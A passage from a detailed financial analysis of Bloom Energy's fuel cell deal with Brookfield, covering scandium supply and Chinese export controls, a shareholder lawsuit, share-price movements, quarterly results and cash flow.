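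Growing to 5 GW would be a much bigger step. The online analysis *Can Bloom Energy build them?* warns that the supply chain for this kind of ceramic barely exists at the volume Bloom would need.

### Brookfield's share of production

Brookfield's $25 billion would buy between 4.4 and 8.5 GW of fuel cells at the prices that AEP's order and the Cheyenne plant imply. The table is based on the assumption that Brookfield spends the money evenly over five years, the period set for the original $5 billion.

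| What the $25 billion pays for | Capacity | Share of output at 2 GW a year | Share of output at 5 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells at $2,944 per kilowatt | 8.5 GW | 85% | 34% |
| Fuel cells at $3,775 per kilowatt | 6.6 GW | 66% | 26% |
| Complete plants at $5,700 per kilowatt | 4.4 GW | 44% | 18% |

If the money pays for complete plants, as seems most likely, Bloom could supply Brookfield from 2 GW of yearly capacity and have about 1.1 GW left for AEP, other buyers and replacement cells. It would need to expand further if Brookfield spent faster or other orders grew as quickly as Bloom hopes.

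### Why the cells need scandium

Scandium oxide helps oxygen ions move through the electrolyte and stops the zirconia from changing crystal structure and cracking as it cools. Yttrium oxide does the same job and is cheaper, but scandium ions are closer in size to zirconium ions, so they distort the crystal less and let oxygen through more easily. Satish Chitoori, Bloom's chief operating officer, says on the company's website that a stack with scandium needs significantly fewer cells for the same power (Chitoori, in *Demystifying Scandium Oxide*, July 2026).

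Using less scandium could shorten the life of the cells, and Bloom would then have to replace the stacks sooner. In a 2014 patent, Bloom noted that zirconia with scandium gradually becomes worse at conducting ions, and that its crystal structure changes at around 580 °C, a temperature the cell passes through whenever it starts up or shuts down. Daldrup and colleagues found that Bloom, in its patents, identifies too little scandium as a cause of faster aging.

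But the remedy in the 2014 patent was to add cerium and either yttrium or ytterbium alongside the scandium. This suggests that the ceramic needs enough additives in total, and that other additives might be able to replace some of the scandium. Chitoori says that Bloom has developed other materials that work similarly, but that scandium oxide is still the best choice for its current fuel cells.

### How Hunterbrook reached 220 tons

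Bloom doesn't disclose how much scandium it uses. In July 2026, Daldrup and colleagues estimated for Hunterbrook that making 5 GW of fuel cells a year in 2030 would take about 220 of the roughly 240 metric tons of scandium oxide produced worldwide. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund stood to gain if investors feared a shortage, because it had bet against Bloom and on a rise in the shares of NioCorp, which hopes to produce scandium in Nebraska.

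The calculation starts with one cell. An electrolyte with an area of 100 square centimeters and a thickness of 100 micrometers has a volume of one cubic centimeter and weighs 5.7 grams. Bloom's patents describe a mix that is about 11% scandium oxide by weight, or 0.62 grams per cell. (Chitoori compares the amount to a sprinkle of salt, which is about right.) At 25 watts per cell, a gigawatt takes 40 million cells:

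scandium oxide in finished cells = 40 million × 0.62 grams = about 25 tons per GW

Bloom has to buy more than this because some parts fail during manufacturing. If 65% to 85% of the material ends up in working cells, Bloom needs 29 to 38 tons per gigawatt.

Hunterbrook checked this against the market. It assumed that solid oxide fuel cells use two-thirds of the world's 60 tons a year and that Bloom makes three-quarters of those cells, so Bloom would use 30 tons a year. Dividing that by the 0.7 to 0.8 GW that Bloom made in 2025, including replacements, gives 37 to 43 tons per gigawatt. Hunterbrook chose 37, so 5 GW would take 185 tons, or about 220 with replacement cells.

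The two methods agree less closely than they appear to. One of Hunterbrook's sources for the two-thirds share was an interview with the head of the Chinese producer Hunan Oriental Scandium, who estimated that fuel cells use 20 tons of scandium out of a world total of 30. With those figures, Bloom would use 15 tons, or about 20 tons per gigawatt. The 100-micrometer thickness comes from a 2021 presentation, and Bloom may have made the electrolyte thinner or increased the power of each cell since then. Daldrup and colleagues found no public evidence that Bloom had cut its use of scandium.

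| Assumption | Tons of scandium oxide per GW | Tons a year for 5 GW plus replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Hunterbrook's main estimate | 37 | 220 |
| 85% of the material ends up in working cells | 29 | 175 |
| Each cell produces 30 watts instead of 25 | 31 | 185 |
| Electrolyte is 75 micrometers thick | 28 | 165 |
| Electrolyte is 75 micrometers thick, with 15% less scandium oxide in the mix | 24 | 140 |
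| Hunan Oriental's market figures | 20 | 120 |
| Hedge Fund Alpha's estimate | 60 | 355 |

Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment publication also critical of Bloom's claims, gives the highest figure. Crossroads estimates that Bloom used 30 to 36 tons in 2025, according to a summary by Longport. Dividing that by Hunterbrook's production figures gives 38 to 51 tons per gigawatt. Outside estimates differ by a factor of three, and Bloom could resolve the disagreement by publishing its own figure.

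### Whether the world produces enough

The world produced about 80 tons of scandium oxide in 2025 and consumed about 60, according to the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Johnston (2026), in *Scandium*). Hunterbrook's 220 tons is nearly three times that production. The Survey's figures are rough, however. Its previous edition, *Scandium* (2025), put production at 40 tons and consumption at 30 to 40. Either the market nearly doubled in a year or the Survey counted scandium it had previously missed.

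All of this scandium is a byproduct, mostly of processing nickel and titanium. China is the leading producer. The Philippines recovers some from nickel ore and sends it to Japan for refining. Australia has large reserves but doesn't produce any yet, and the United States mines none.

Hunterbrook's forecast of 240 tons in 2030 includes about 160 from China. Hunterbrook discounts new Western projects according to how likely they are to open. Sunrise Energy Metals plans to produce 60 tons a year in Australia from about 2028, and the defense company Lockheed Martin has an option on the first 15. NioCorp plans about 100 tons a year but still needs up to $800 million in loans, and doesn't expect its first products of any kind until late 2029.

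In Hunterbrook's model, the supply of scandium in 2030 would be 240 tons. Other buyers would want 90 tons, leaving 150 for Bloom, which would need 220. At 37 tons per gigawatt, 150 tons would be enough for replacements and about 3.1 GW of new fuel cells. Without Chinese scandium, Bloom would have about 60 tons, enough for only 0.7 GW of new fuel cells. But at 24 tons per gigawatt, the 150 tons would cover the full 5 GW. The forecast shortage therefore depends on Bloom making little progress in using less scandium.

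A shortage in 2026 is unlikely even on Hunterbrook's figures. Bloom would need about 50 to 60 tons to meet its sales forecast and supply replacements, and Hunterbrook's model shows 83 tons available to Bloom. Daldrup and colleagues warned of a shortage that year only if Bloom made 2 GW of fuel cells.

Bloom could also get more scandium by paying more for it. Scandium oxide cost about $640 per kilogram in 2025, so 37 tons would cost $24 million, less than 1% of what Bloom charges for a gigawatt of fuel cells. At ten times that price, scandium would still cost only about 6% of what Bloom charges. Bloom could outbid most other users, and a much higher price would encourage more titanium and nickel processors to recover the metal, though they would need years to build the equipment.

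Bloom may also have a stockpile of scandium oxide. Daldrup and colleagues doubt this because Bloom's inventory of raw materials has grown more slowly than its sales. But 100 tons of scandium oxide would cost $64 million at the 2025 price, and Bloom had $400 million of raw materials in March 2026, so its inventory could include a stockpile that would last a year or more.

### China's export licenses

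In April 2025, China began requiring an export license for scandium metal, alloys, oxides and compounds. A salesperson at Hunan Oriental told Hunterbrook that the foreign company that will use the material has to describe its business, finances and products, even if it buys through another country. China's Ministry of Commerce then decides, usually in about 45 days.

The ministry can cut off supply without announcing a ban. Yttrium came under the same controls, and China's exports of it to the United States fell from 333 tons in the eight months before April 2025 to 17 tons in the eight months after. Bloom does not seem to have had a similar drop in supply, as its product revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

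The American government said in November 2025 that China would issue general licenses, which cover many shipments at once and would in effect end the April controls. Johnston reports that by December, China had given these licenses to some exporters but kept the controls in place. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said China had agreed to address shortages of several metals, including scandium. In *The Sixty-Ton Problem*, Bazilian, Amoah and Matisek (2026) call the agreement an important but small first step.

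China has also drawn up a broader rule, which it suspended until November 10, 2026, as part of a trade truce. It would require foreign companies to get a Chinese license to sell products containing even 0.1% Chinese rare earths, the group of metals that includes scandium. If China enforces the rule, companies that make ceramic plates with Chinese scandium in Thailand or South Korea would probably need a license to ship them to Bloom.

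### The evidence for Chinese supply

Sridhar told investors on an April 2025 earnings call that "there is no China supply chain for us". But Hunan Oriental sent scandium oxide directly to Bloom's Newark factory at least four times between August 2023 and May 2024, according to trade data that Daldrup and colleagues examined. A Hunan Oriental salesperson told them that the company was still Bloom's largest scandium supplier but did not export directly to the United States. The salesperson had a reason to exaggerate to a potential customer, but Hunan Oriental's logo was on display at Bloom's supplier conference in May 2026.

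The strongest evidence of an indirect route involves Thailand, which is not a known scandium producer. Between July 2024 and November 2025, a Thai subsidiary of China's Three Circle Group shipped more than 154 tons of ceramic electrolyte to Bloom. If all of that weight was electrolyte with the dimensions Hunterbrook assumed, it would make 27 million cells, enough for almost 700 MW. Three Circle has told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it buys its main raw materials in China and supplies the Thai factory with raw materials from there.

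The evidence for the other routes is weaker. Bloom buys scandium-bearing powder from the Japanese company DKK, which has a trading subsidiary in Shanghai, but Japan also refines scandium from the Philippines. Johnston attributes 89% of American scandium oxide imports from 2021 to 2024 to Japan and 11% to China. Those figures leave out scandium inside ceramic parts, and total imports were only about 4 tons in 2025. If Bloom used around 30 tons that year, most of it must have arrived in processed materials or parts, or come from stock. The South Korean ceramics company Amosense supplies Bloom with plates made from a Chinese-owned firm's powder, and Hunterbrook infers that the scandium is Chinese too.

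The small supply of scandium outside China also makes it likely that Bloom uses Chinese scandium. Hunterbrook expected producers outside China to make about 17 tons in 2026, roughly a third of what Bloom would need. Crossroads estimated that two-thirds of Bloom's scandium came from China in 2025. Even if both estimates overstate Bloom's reliance on China, Bloom is probably still using some Chinese scandium.

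### Bloom's reply

Bloom published Chitoori's article the day before Hunterbrook's report came out, after Hunterbrook had sent Bloom questions. Two days later, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Bloom rejected Hunterbrook's conclusions on scandium. It said it had enough scandium for its current demand and backlog, did not depend on China now or for future growth, and had "clear visibility" of supplies for 25 GW a year.

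"Not dependent on China" is a weaker claim than having no Chinese supply chain. It could be true even if Bloom buys a lot of Chinese scandium, as long as it could replace it in time. Bloom hasn't shown that it could. Its annual report says that the company has no significant exposure to China, but also that China supplies rare earths for electronic parts that Bloom's suppliers use. (That disclosure doesn't mention the scandium in the cells.)

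The 25 GW claim makes more sense as an estimate of how much scandium producers could recover than of how much they already produce. Even if Bloom bought all 80 tons produced in 2025, it would have only 3.2 tons per gigawatt for 25 GW of cells, about an eighth of what Hunterbrook calculates is in the finished cells. Current production could support the claim only if Bloom's cells need far less scandium than its patents suggest. At 25 to 37 tons per gigawatt, 25 GW would take about 620 to 925 tons. Chitoori writes that titanium processing alone could yield several hundred tons a year, and that more than half of this processing takes place outside China.

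Very little of that recovery happens in the West today. Hedge Fund Alpha estimates that the West produces about 3 tons of scandium a year from titanium processing, all at Rio Tinto's plant in Quebec. Canada is helping to pay to expand that plant's output to 9 tons a year, and the US government plans to buy more than 6 tons over five years for its defense stockpile. Bloom says it has developed its own ways to recover scandium from industrial waste, but it doesn't say where they are used or how much scandium they produce. An attempt to concentrate scandium from old mine waste in Montana ended in 2016.

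Bloom says it buys scandium oxide from several countries and believes it is the world's largest consumer of it. It keeps its suppliers and the amounts it buys confidential, and it hasn't published the scandium content of its cells, the size of any stockpile or the share of its supply that comes from China. Confidentiality may help it negotiate prices, but Bloom could publish the Chinese share without naming a supplier.

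### The shareholder lawsuit

Investors have sued Bloom over its statements about China. The proposed class action covers people who bought its securities between February 27, 2025 and July 8, 2026. Hunterbrook published its report on that last day, and Bloom's shares fell 5.7%. According to Glancy Law's *Bloom Energy Corporation* (2026), the complaint alleges that Bloom obtained Chinese scandium through intermediaries and understated its reliance on it. The firm is looking for clients in the case and its account of the facts comes from Hunterbrook, so the lawsuit adds little independent evidence.

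The case is at an early stage, with no public sign of a ruling on the claims. Investors had until September 28, 2026 to apply to lead it, and another law firm was still advertising for applicants a week before the deadline (Robbins Geller's *1 WEEK BE INVESTOR DEADLINE* (2026)). To win, the investors would have to show that Bloom's statements were false or misleading in a way that mattered to shareholders, and that the company knew this or was reckless about it. American law normally prevents them from demanding internal documents until a judge has rejected any motion to dismiss. If the case gets that far, Bloom may have to hand over its scandium purchase records.

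## How investors valued the deal

Bloom's shares rose 26.5% on October 13, 2025, the day the company announced its first agreement with Brookfield. They closed at $109.91, up from about $86.87 the session before, which added more than $5 billion to Bloom's market value. The shares have since traded above $350 and below $180, often for reasons that had little to do with Brookfield.

### The rise on October 13, 2025

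News reports of the rise in Bloom's share price ranged from 24.5% to more than 35%, mainly because reporters checked the price at different times. Few investors trade before the New York market opens, so a small number of orders can move the price a lot.

| Time on October 13 | Price | Rise from the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | $113.72 | 31% |
| Morning | $108.17 | 24.5% |
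| Highest point of the session | $115.20 | 33% |
| Close | $109.91 | 26.5% |

The first two prices come from successive versions of Reuters' *Brookfield backs Bloom Energy with $5 billion for fuel cells* (2025), and the last two from Ballesteros's *Bloom Energy (BE) Soars to New High on $5-Billion Backing from Brookfield* (2025). The figure of more than 35%, from Jain's *Bloom Energy Stock Soars Following $5 Billion Brookfield Deal*, also describes trading before the market opened. It implies a price above $117, which the shares never reached during the session. Martin's *Bloom Energy Stock Shines on AI Data Center Partnership* (2025) gives a rise of 30.2% at a price of $108.97, but that price was only 25% up. The close is the best measure because it came after investors had a full day to read the terms.

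Bloomberg's *Brookfield’s $5 Billion Deal Spurs Rally in Bloom Energy Shares* (2025) described the rise in Bloom's shares after the deal as their biggest one-day gain in almost a year. The shares had jumped 59% on November 15, 2024, after American Electric Power said it would use Bloom's fuel cells to supply data centers.

### Why the gain was larger than the deal

Bloom had an average of 234.9 million shares in the third quarter of 2025, so:

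one-day gain = ($109.91 − $86.87) × 234.9 million = $5.4 billion

Bloom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, was 29% in 2025, according to Bloom Energy (2026). If Brookfield spent the full $5 billion on Bloom's products at that margin, Bloom would make a gross profit of $1.45 billion, equal to a little over a quarter of the gain.

Even $1.45 billion overstates what the deal was worth to Bloom, because that sum, spread evenly over the framework's five years and discounted at 10% a year, was worth about $1.1 billion on the day, before subtracting research, overheads and tax. Bloom's market value also rose by more than the full $5 billion, so the deal alone couldn't have justified the gain even if the fuel cells had cost nothing to make.

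At a 29% margin, Bloom would need $18.7 billion of sales to make $5.4 billion of gross profit. Investors were in effect counting on almost $14 billion of sales beyond Brookfield's $5 billion, or on much better margins. Oppenheimer analysts quoted by Bloomberg expected some of both. They thought the deal would validate Bloom's technology for AI, large clusters of machines would be cheaper to service, and Brookfield could help finance other customers who wanted to lease. Maintaining Brookfield's own 1.3 GW of machines would add only about $35 million of gross profit a year at Bloom's service margin in late 2025.

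Investors may also have thought that Bloom, with almost $4 billion of accumulated losses, was now less likely to run short of money. The American stock market rose about 1.6% that day, which could explain a few hundred million dollars of the gain. And some buyers may have misunderstood the deal. Ballesteros described it as an investment that Bloom had secured and called the money "fresh funds", although Brookfield had agreed to pay for fuel cells, not to put cash into the company.

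### The share price through December 2026

The market values below use the share counts that Bloom reported nearest to each date.

| Date | Price | Kind of price | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 10, 2025 | About $86.87 | Close | $20 billion |
| October 13, 2025 | $109.91 | Close | $26 billion |
| Early November 2025 | $142.37 | Close | $33 billion |
| Start of 2026 | About $87 or $99 | Calculated from later reports | $24 billion or $28 billion |
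| June 30, 2026 | $302.70 | Close | $89 billion |
| Highest in the year to December 2026 | $351.28 | 52-week high | $103 billion |
| July 8, 2026 | $254.29 | Close | $75 billion |
| October 22, 2026 | About $218 | Close, before the results | $64 billion |
| Mid-November 2026 | $177.28 | Reported low | $52 billion |
| December 3, 2026 | $225.79 | Morning | $66 billion |

The November 2025 peak in Bloom's share price followed strong quarterly results as well as the Brookfield deal. Bloom used the high price to borrow $2.2 billion. Particle.news' *Bloom Energy Shares Set Record High After Upsized $2.2 Billion Notes Deal* describes a sale of convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, in this case at 52.5% above the market price. The amount borrowed was more than twice what the joint ventures with Brookfield spent on Bloom's equipment in the second half of 2025. Unlike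 money from equipment sales, it has to be repaid or converted into shares, but it left Bloom with $2.45 billion in cash at the end of the year.

By the start of 2026, Bloom's shares had lost half or all of their gain from October 13. Jadeja (2026), in *Bloom Energy Is Up Over 120% This Year. Can It Keep Running?*, gives two figures for their rise in 2026, 129% and 160%. The first implies that they started the year at about $99, which is a loss of half the gain, and the second at about $87, which is a loss of all of it.

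When the companies raised the framework to $25 billion on June 30, 2026, Bloom's shares rose 12% in after-hours trading, Bafna reported for Reuters. That would have put them at about $339. But by midday on July 1 they had traded between $286.51 and $320.00 and were at $308.71, only 2% above the previous close, according to the Miami Herald's *Bloom Energy expands AI infrastructure partnership with Brookfield to $25B*.

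A 2% rise in the shares added about $1.8 billion to Bloom's value. At the second quarter's gross margin of 33.4%, the extra $20 billion of financing could bring Bloom up to $6.7 billion in gross profit. The gain in value was about a quarter of the potential gross profit, compared with almost four times in October 2025. Investors had probably already expected much more business, since the share price had at least tripled since the start of the year. They may also have given less weight to a second framework that again had no minimum.

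On July 8, Hunterbrook published its report on Bloom's accounting and demand, and the shares fell 5.7%, taking about $4.5 billion off the company's value. The report was probably the main cause of that day's fall, but it can't have caused the larger fall of 11% between June 30 and July 7, before it came out.

The shares were back at about $294 on October 2. Bloom had just joined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. The price then fell by about a quarter in the three weeks before the third-quarter results. On October 22, a few hours before Bloom published them, the shares were down 11% from that morning's opening price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026).

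Bloom's shares fell even though its results beat analysts' forecasts. They lost another 7% in after-hours trading, and StockStory's *Why Bloom Energy (BE) shares are falling today* (2026) shows them at $192.79 the next day, down 11.5%, though this may not be the closing price. The cash outflow and the finance chief's warning about 2027 margins are plausible reasons, but the shares were already falling before Bloom disclosed either.

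In *Bloom Energy Is Down 26% in a Month*, Moadel (2026) reported that Bloom's shares were still sliding on November 16. During the slide, they had jumped 15% on November 11 after good results from CoreWeave, a Bloom customer. By December 3 they had recovered to $225.79. Jadeja puts the rise over the previous week at 34%, which implies a price near $168 in late November, below the mid-November low given in the same article.

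### Bloom's results

| Period | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Net income | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2,024 million | 37% | −$88 million | $114 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $751 million | 130% | $71 million | $74 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1,065 million | 166% | $196 million | $226 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1,235 million | 138% | $250 million | −$27 million |

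Bloom would have made a small profit in 2025 without two financing costs. It paid $66 million to persuade some lenders to convert their notes into shares early, and lost $32 million retiring other debt.

In February 2026, Bloom forecast revenue of $3.1 billion to $3.3 billion for the year. It has since raised the forecast three times, most recently to between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion, which implies fourth-quarter revenue of $1.35 billion to $1.55 billion. According to 董, management said on the October call that the final figure would depend on a few deliveries near the end of the year and on whether customers were ready for them. A weak or strong fourth quarter may therefore reflect the timing of deliveries more than demand.

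Before the Brookfield deal, Bloom's market value was about 10 times its 2025 revenue. On December 3, 2026, it was about 15 times the revenue forecast for 2026. The increase in value therefore came more from rising sales than from investors paying more for each dollar of sales.

Bloom's after-tax profit is higher than it would be if the company were taxed at the normal rate. In the second quarter, it set aside $1.5 million for income tax on a pre-tax profit of $200 million, presumably because it can offset losses from earlier years. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax would have been about $42 million.

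The higher share price may also have made Bloom's discount to Oracle more expensive. Bloom valued Oracle's warrant at $55.9 million at the end of 2025, but its June 2026 balance sheet includes $306.5 million for shares promised to a "customer's customer", probably under the same warrant.

### How a profitable quarter used up cash

Bloom made a $250 million profit in the third quarter of 2026, but its operations used $27.1 million more cash than they brought in. Bloom counts a sale toward profit when the buyer takes control of the fuel cells, even if the cash arrives later. EconoTimes' *Bloom Energy Reports $27.1 Million Q3 Cash Outflow Despite Earnings Beat* (2026) explains that Bloom may record product revenue before it reaches the contract milestones that allow it to bill the buyer.

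Suppose Bloom spends $65 million making fuel cells, then delivers them in September at a price of $100 million. The contract lets it bill $40 million on delivery and the rest when the fuel cells start up in January. Bloom records $35 million of gross profit for the quarter, but even if the buyer pays the first bill immediately, Bloom has $25 million less cash than before it made the fuel cells.

For the whole company:

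operating cash flow = net income + expenses that use no cash − increase in working capital

Non-cash expenses, such as depreciation and share-based pay, came to just under $80 million in the second quarter. If they were similar in the third quarter, working capital must have absorbed about $350 million in cash. Edwards, the finance chief, attributed this mainly to inventory, unpaid bills and contract assets, which are sales that Bloom has recorded but not yet billed.

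These items also absorbed $251 million in the second quarter, but customer deposits and advance payments brought in $212 million, so cash flow was positive. By the end of June, Bloom held $445 million of such payments, three times as much as at the end of 2025, so customers had more of their own money at stake.

Bloom also spent $153.5 million on factories and equipment in the third quarter, which brought free cash flow to −$180.6 million. Free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was still positive, at about $42 million.

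One quarter like this is normal for a fast-growing manufacturer. Contract assets are the figure to watch, because they would also grow if buyers took fuel cells for sites that weren't ready to use them. The portion Bloom expected to bill within a year doubled in the first half of 2026, to $365 million, while quarterly revenue grew 37%. Edwards expects growth to tie up still more cash.

### The optimists and the sceptics

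Optimists mainly argue that AI companies need power quickly and Bloom can supply it. Evercore ISI's analysts made this case on the day of the first deal, saying "speed to power is paramount". BTIG's analysts, led by Gregory Lewis, also credited cheaper manufacturing and a tenfold increase in the fuel cells' power output over a decade. They raised their price target from $80 to $145 after Bloom's October 2025 results, according to Webull's *Bloom Energy's Power Play With Data Centers Sends Stock Skyrocketing*. RBC Capital Markets said the $25 billion framework was larger than expected and showed strong demand. Barclays recommended the shares in early November 2026, after they had fallen.

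Jefferies was more cautious about the first deal, saying that investors' confidence depended on seeing Bloom's sales and capacity plans for 2027, according to Latitude Media. At the time, analysts expected Bloom to sell about 500 MW in 2026, and Jefferies thought it might sell 1.35 GW in 2027. Bloom's latest forecast implies sales of 1.0 to 1.3 GW in 2026 at the prices AEP seems to have paid, which would nearly reach Jefferies' 2027 figure a year early.

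Jadeja objects to the price of Bloom's shares, not to the company. The article rates the shares a "hold", with a target of $222.79, because the price already reflects much of the profit that Bloom might make in 2027. The model behind the target gives a range of $176 to $307, which is too wide to help a buyer much.

Hunterbrook, whose affiliated fund was betting against the shares, makes the most serious charges, including that Brookfield's purchases exaggerate demand. One figure from Bloom Energy weakens the charge for 2026, since related parties accounted for only $2.8 million of its $1,065 million revenue in the second quarter. (Brookfield could still have financed some of the other purchases through companies in which Bloom has no stake.)

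The optimists also have interests at stake. Evercore, Oppenheimer, BTIG, RBC and Barclays sell services to companies, as does Jefferies, and a bank that criticizes a company may find it harder to win its business. Banks have to disclose such ties in their research notes, but news reports usually omit the disclosures. In an enthusiastic article about Bloom, Martin notes that the shares were already a "Top Stock Pick for 2025".

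Much of the disagreement is about how large Bloom has to become to justify a value of $66 billion. If investors eventually pay 25 times yearly profit, a fairly generous multiple for a mature manufacturer, Bloom would need to earn about $2.6 billion a year. At the third quarter's net margin of 20%, that would take revenue of about $13 billion, or 3 to 4 GW of fuel cells a year at AEP's prices. This is possible, since Bloom says its sites could support 5 GW, but it is about three times what Bloom expects to sell in 2026. Bloom would also have to keep its margins while paying more tax and facing more competition from turbine makers.

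### What Brookfield's investors could gain or lose

Brookfield has agreed not to own or trade Bloom's shares, so its shareholders and the investors in its fund do not profit directly when Bloom's share price rises. Bloom's shareholders received the whole $5.4 billion gain on October 13.

Brookfield's shareholders benefit mainly from the fees it charges for managing other people's money, and usually from a share of the profits if a fund does well. Brookfield hasn't published the AI fund's fees. At 1.25% a year, within the usual range for such funds, $10 billion of equity would bring in $125 million a year. Brookfield has also put some of its own money into the fund, which its shareholders could lose. But $5 billion is only about 0.5% of the assets it manages, and even $25 billion is about 2.5%. The greater danger for shareholders is that a bad result would make it harder for Brookfield to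 raise its next fund.

The fund's investors, including Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, have much more at stake because they own most of the equity in the fuel cell projects and are paid only after the lenders. Long contracts make their income fairly predictable but also limit it. A project that sells electricity at a fixed price earns no more if Bloom's business grows tenfold.

Borrowing makes their losses larger. Suppose the $378 million purchase in the earlier example, funded with 60% debt, turned out to be worth 20% less than it cost, perhaps because the cells aged quickly or the customer left. The venture would still owe its lenders everything it borrowed, so the equity would fall by half, from $151 million to about $76 million.

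With the same share of debt, $25 billion of projects would need $10 billion of equity. That is the fund's whole target, so fuel cells could crowd out its other investments unless co-investors put up much of the money. Investing in data centers and computing equipment as well would not protect the fund's investors much against a fall in demand for AI, because all of these investments would suffer at once.
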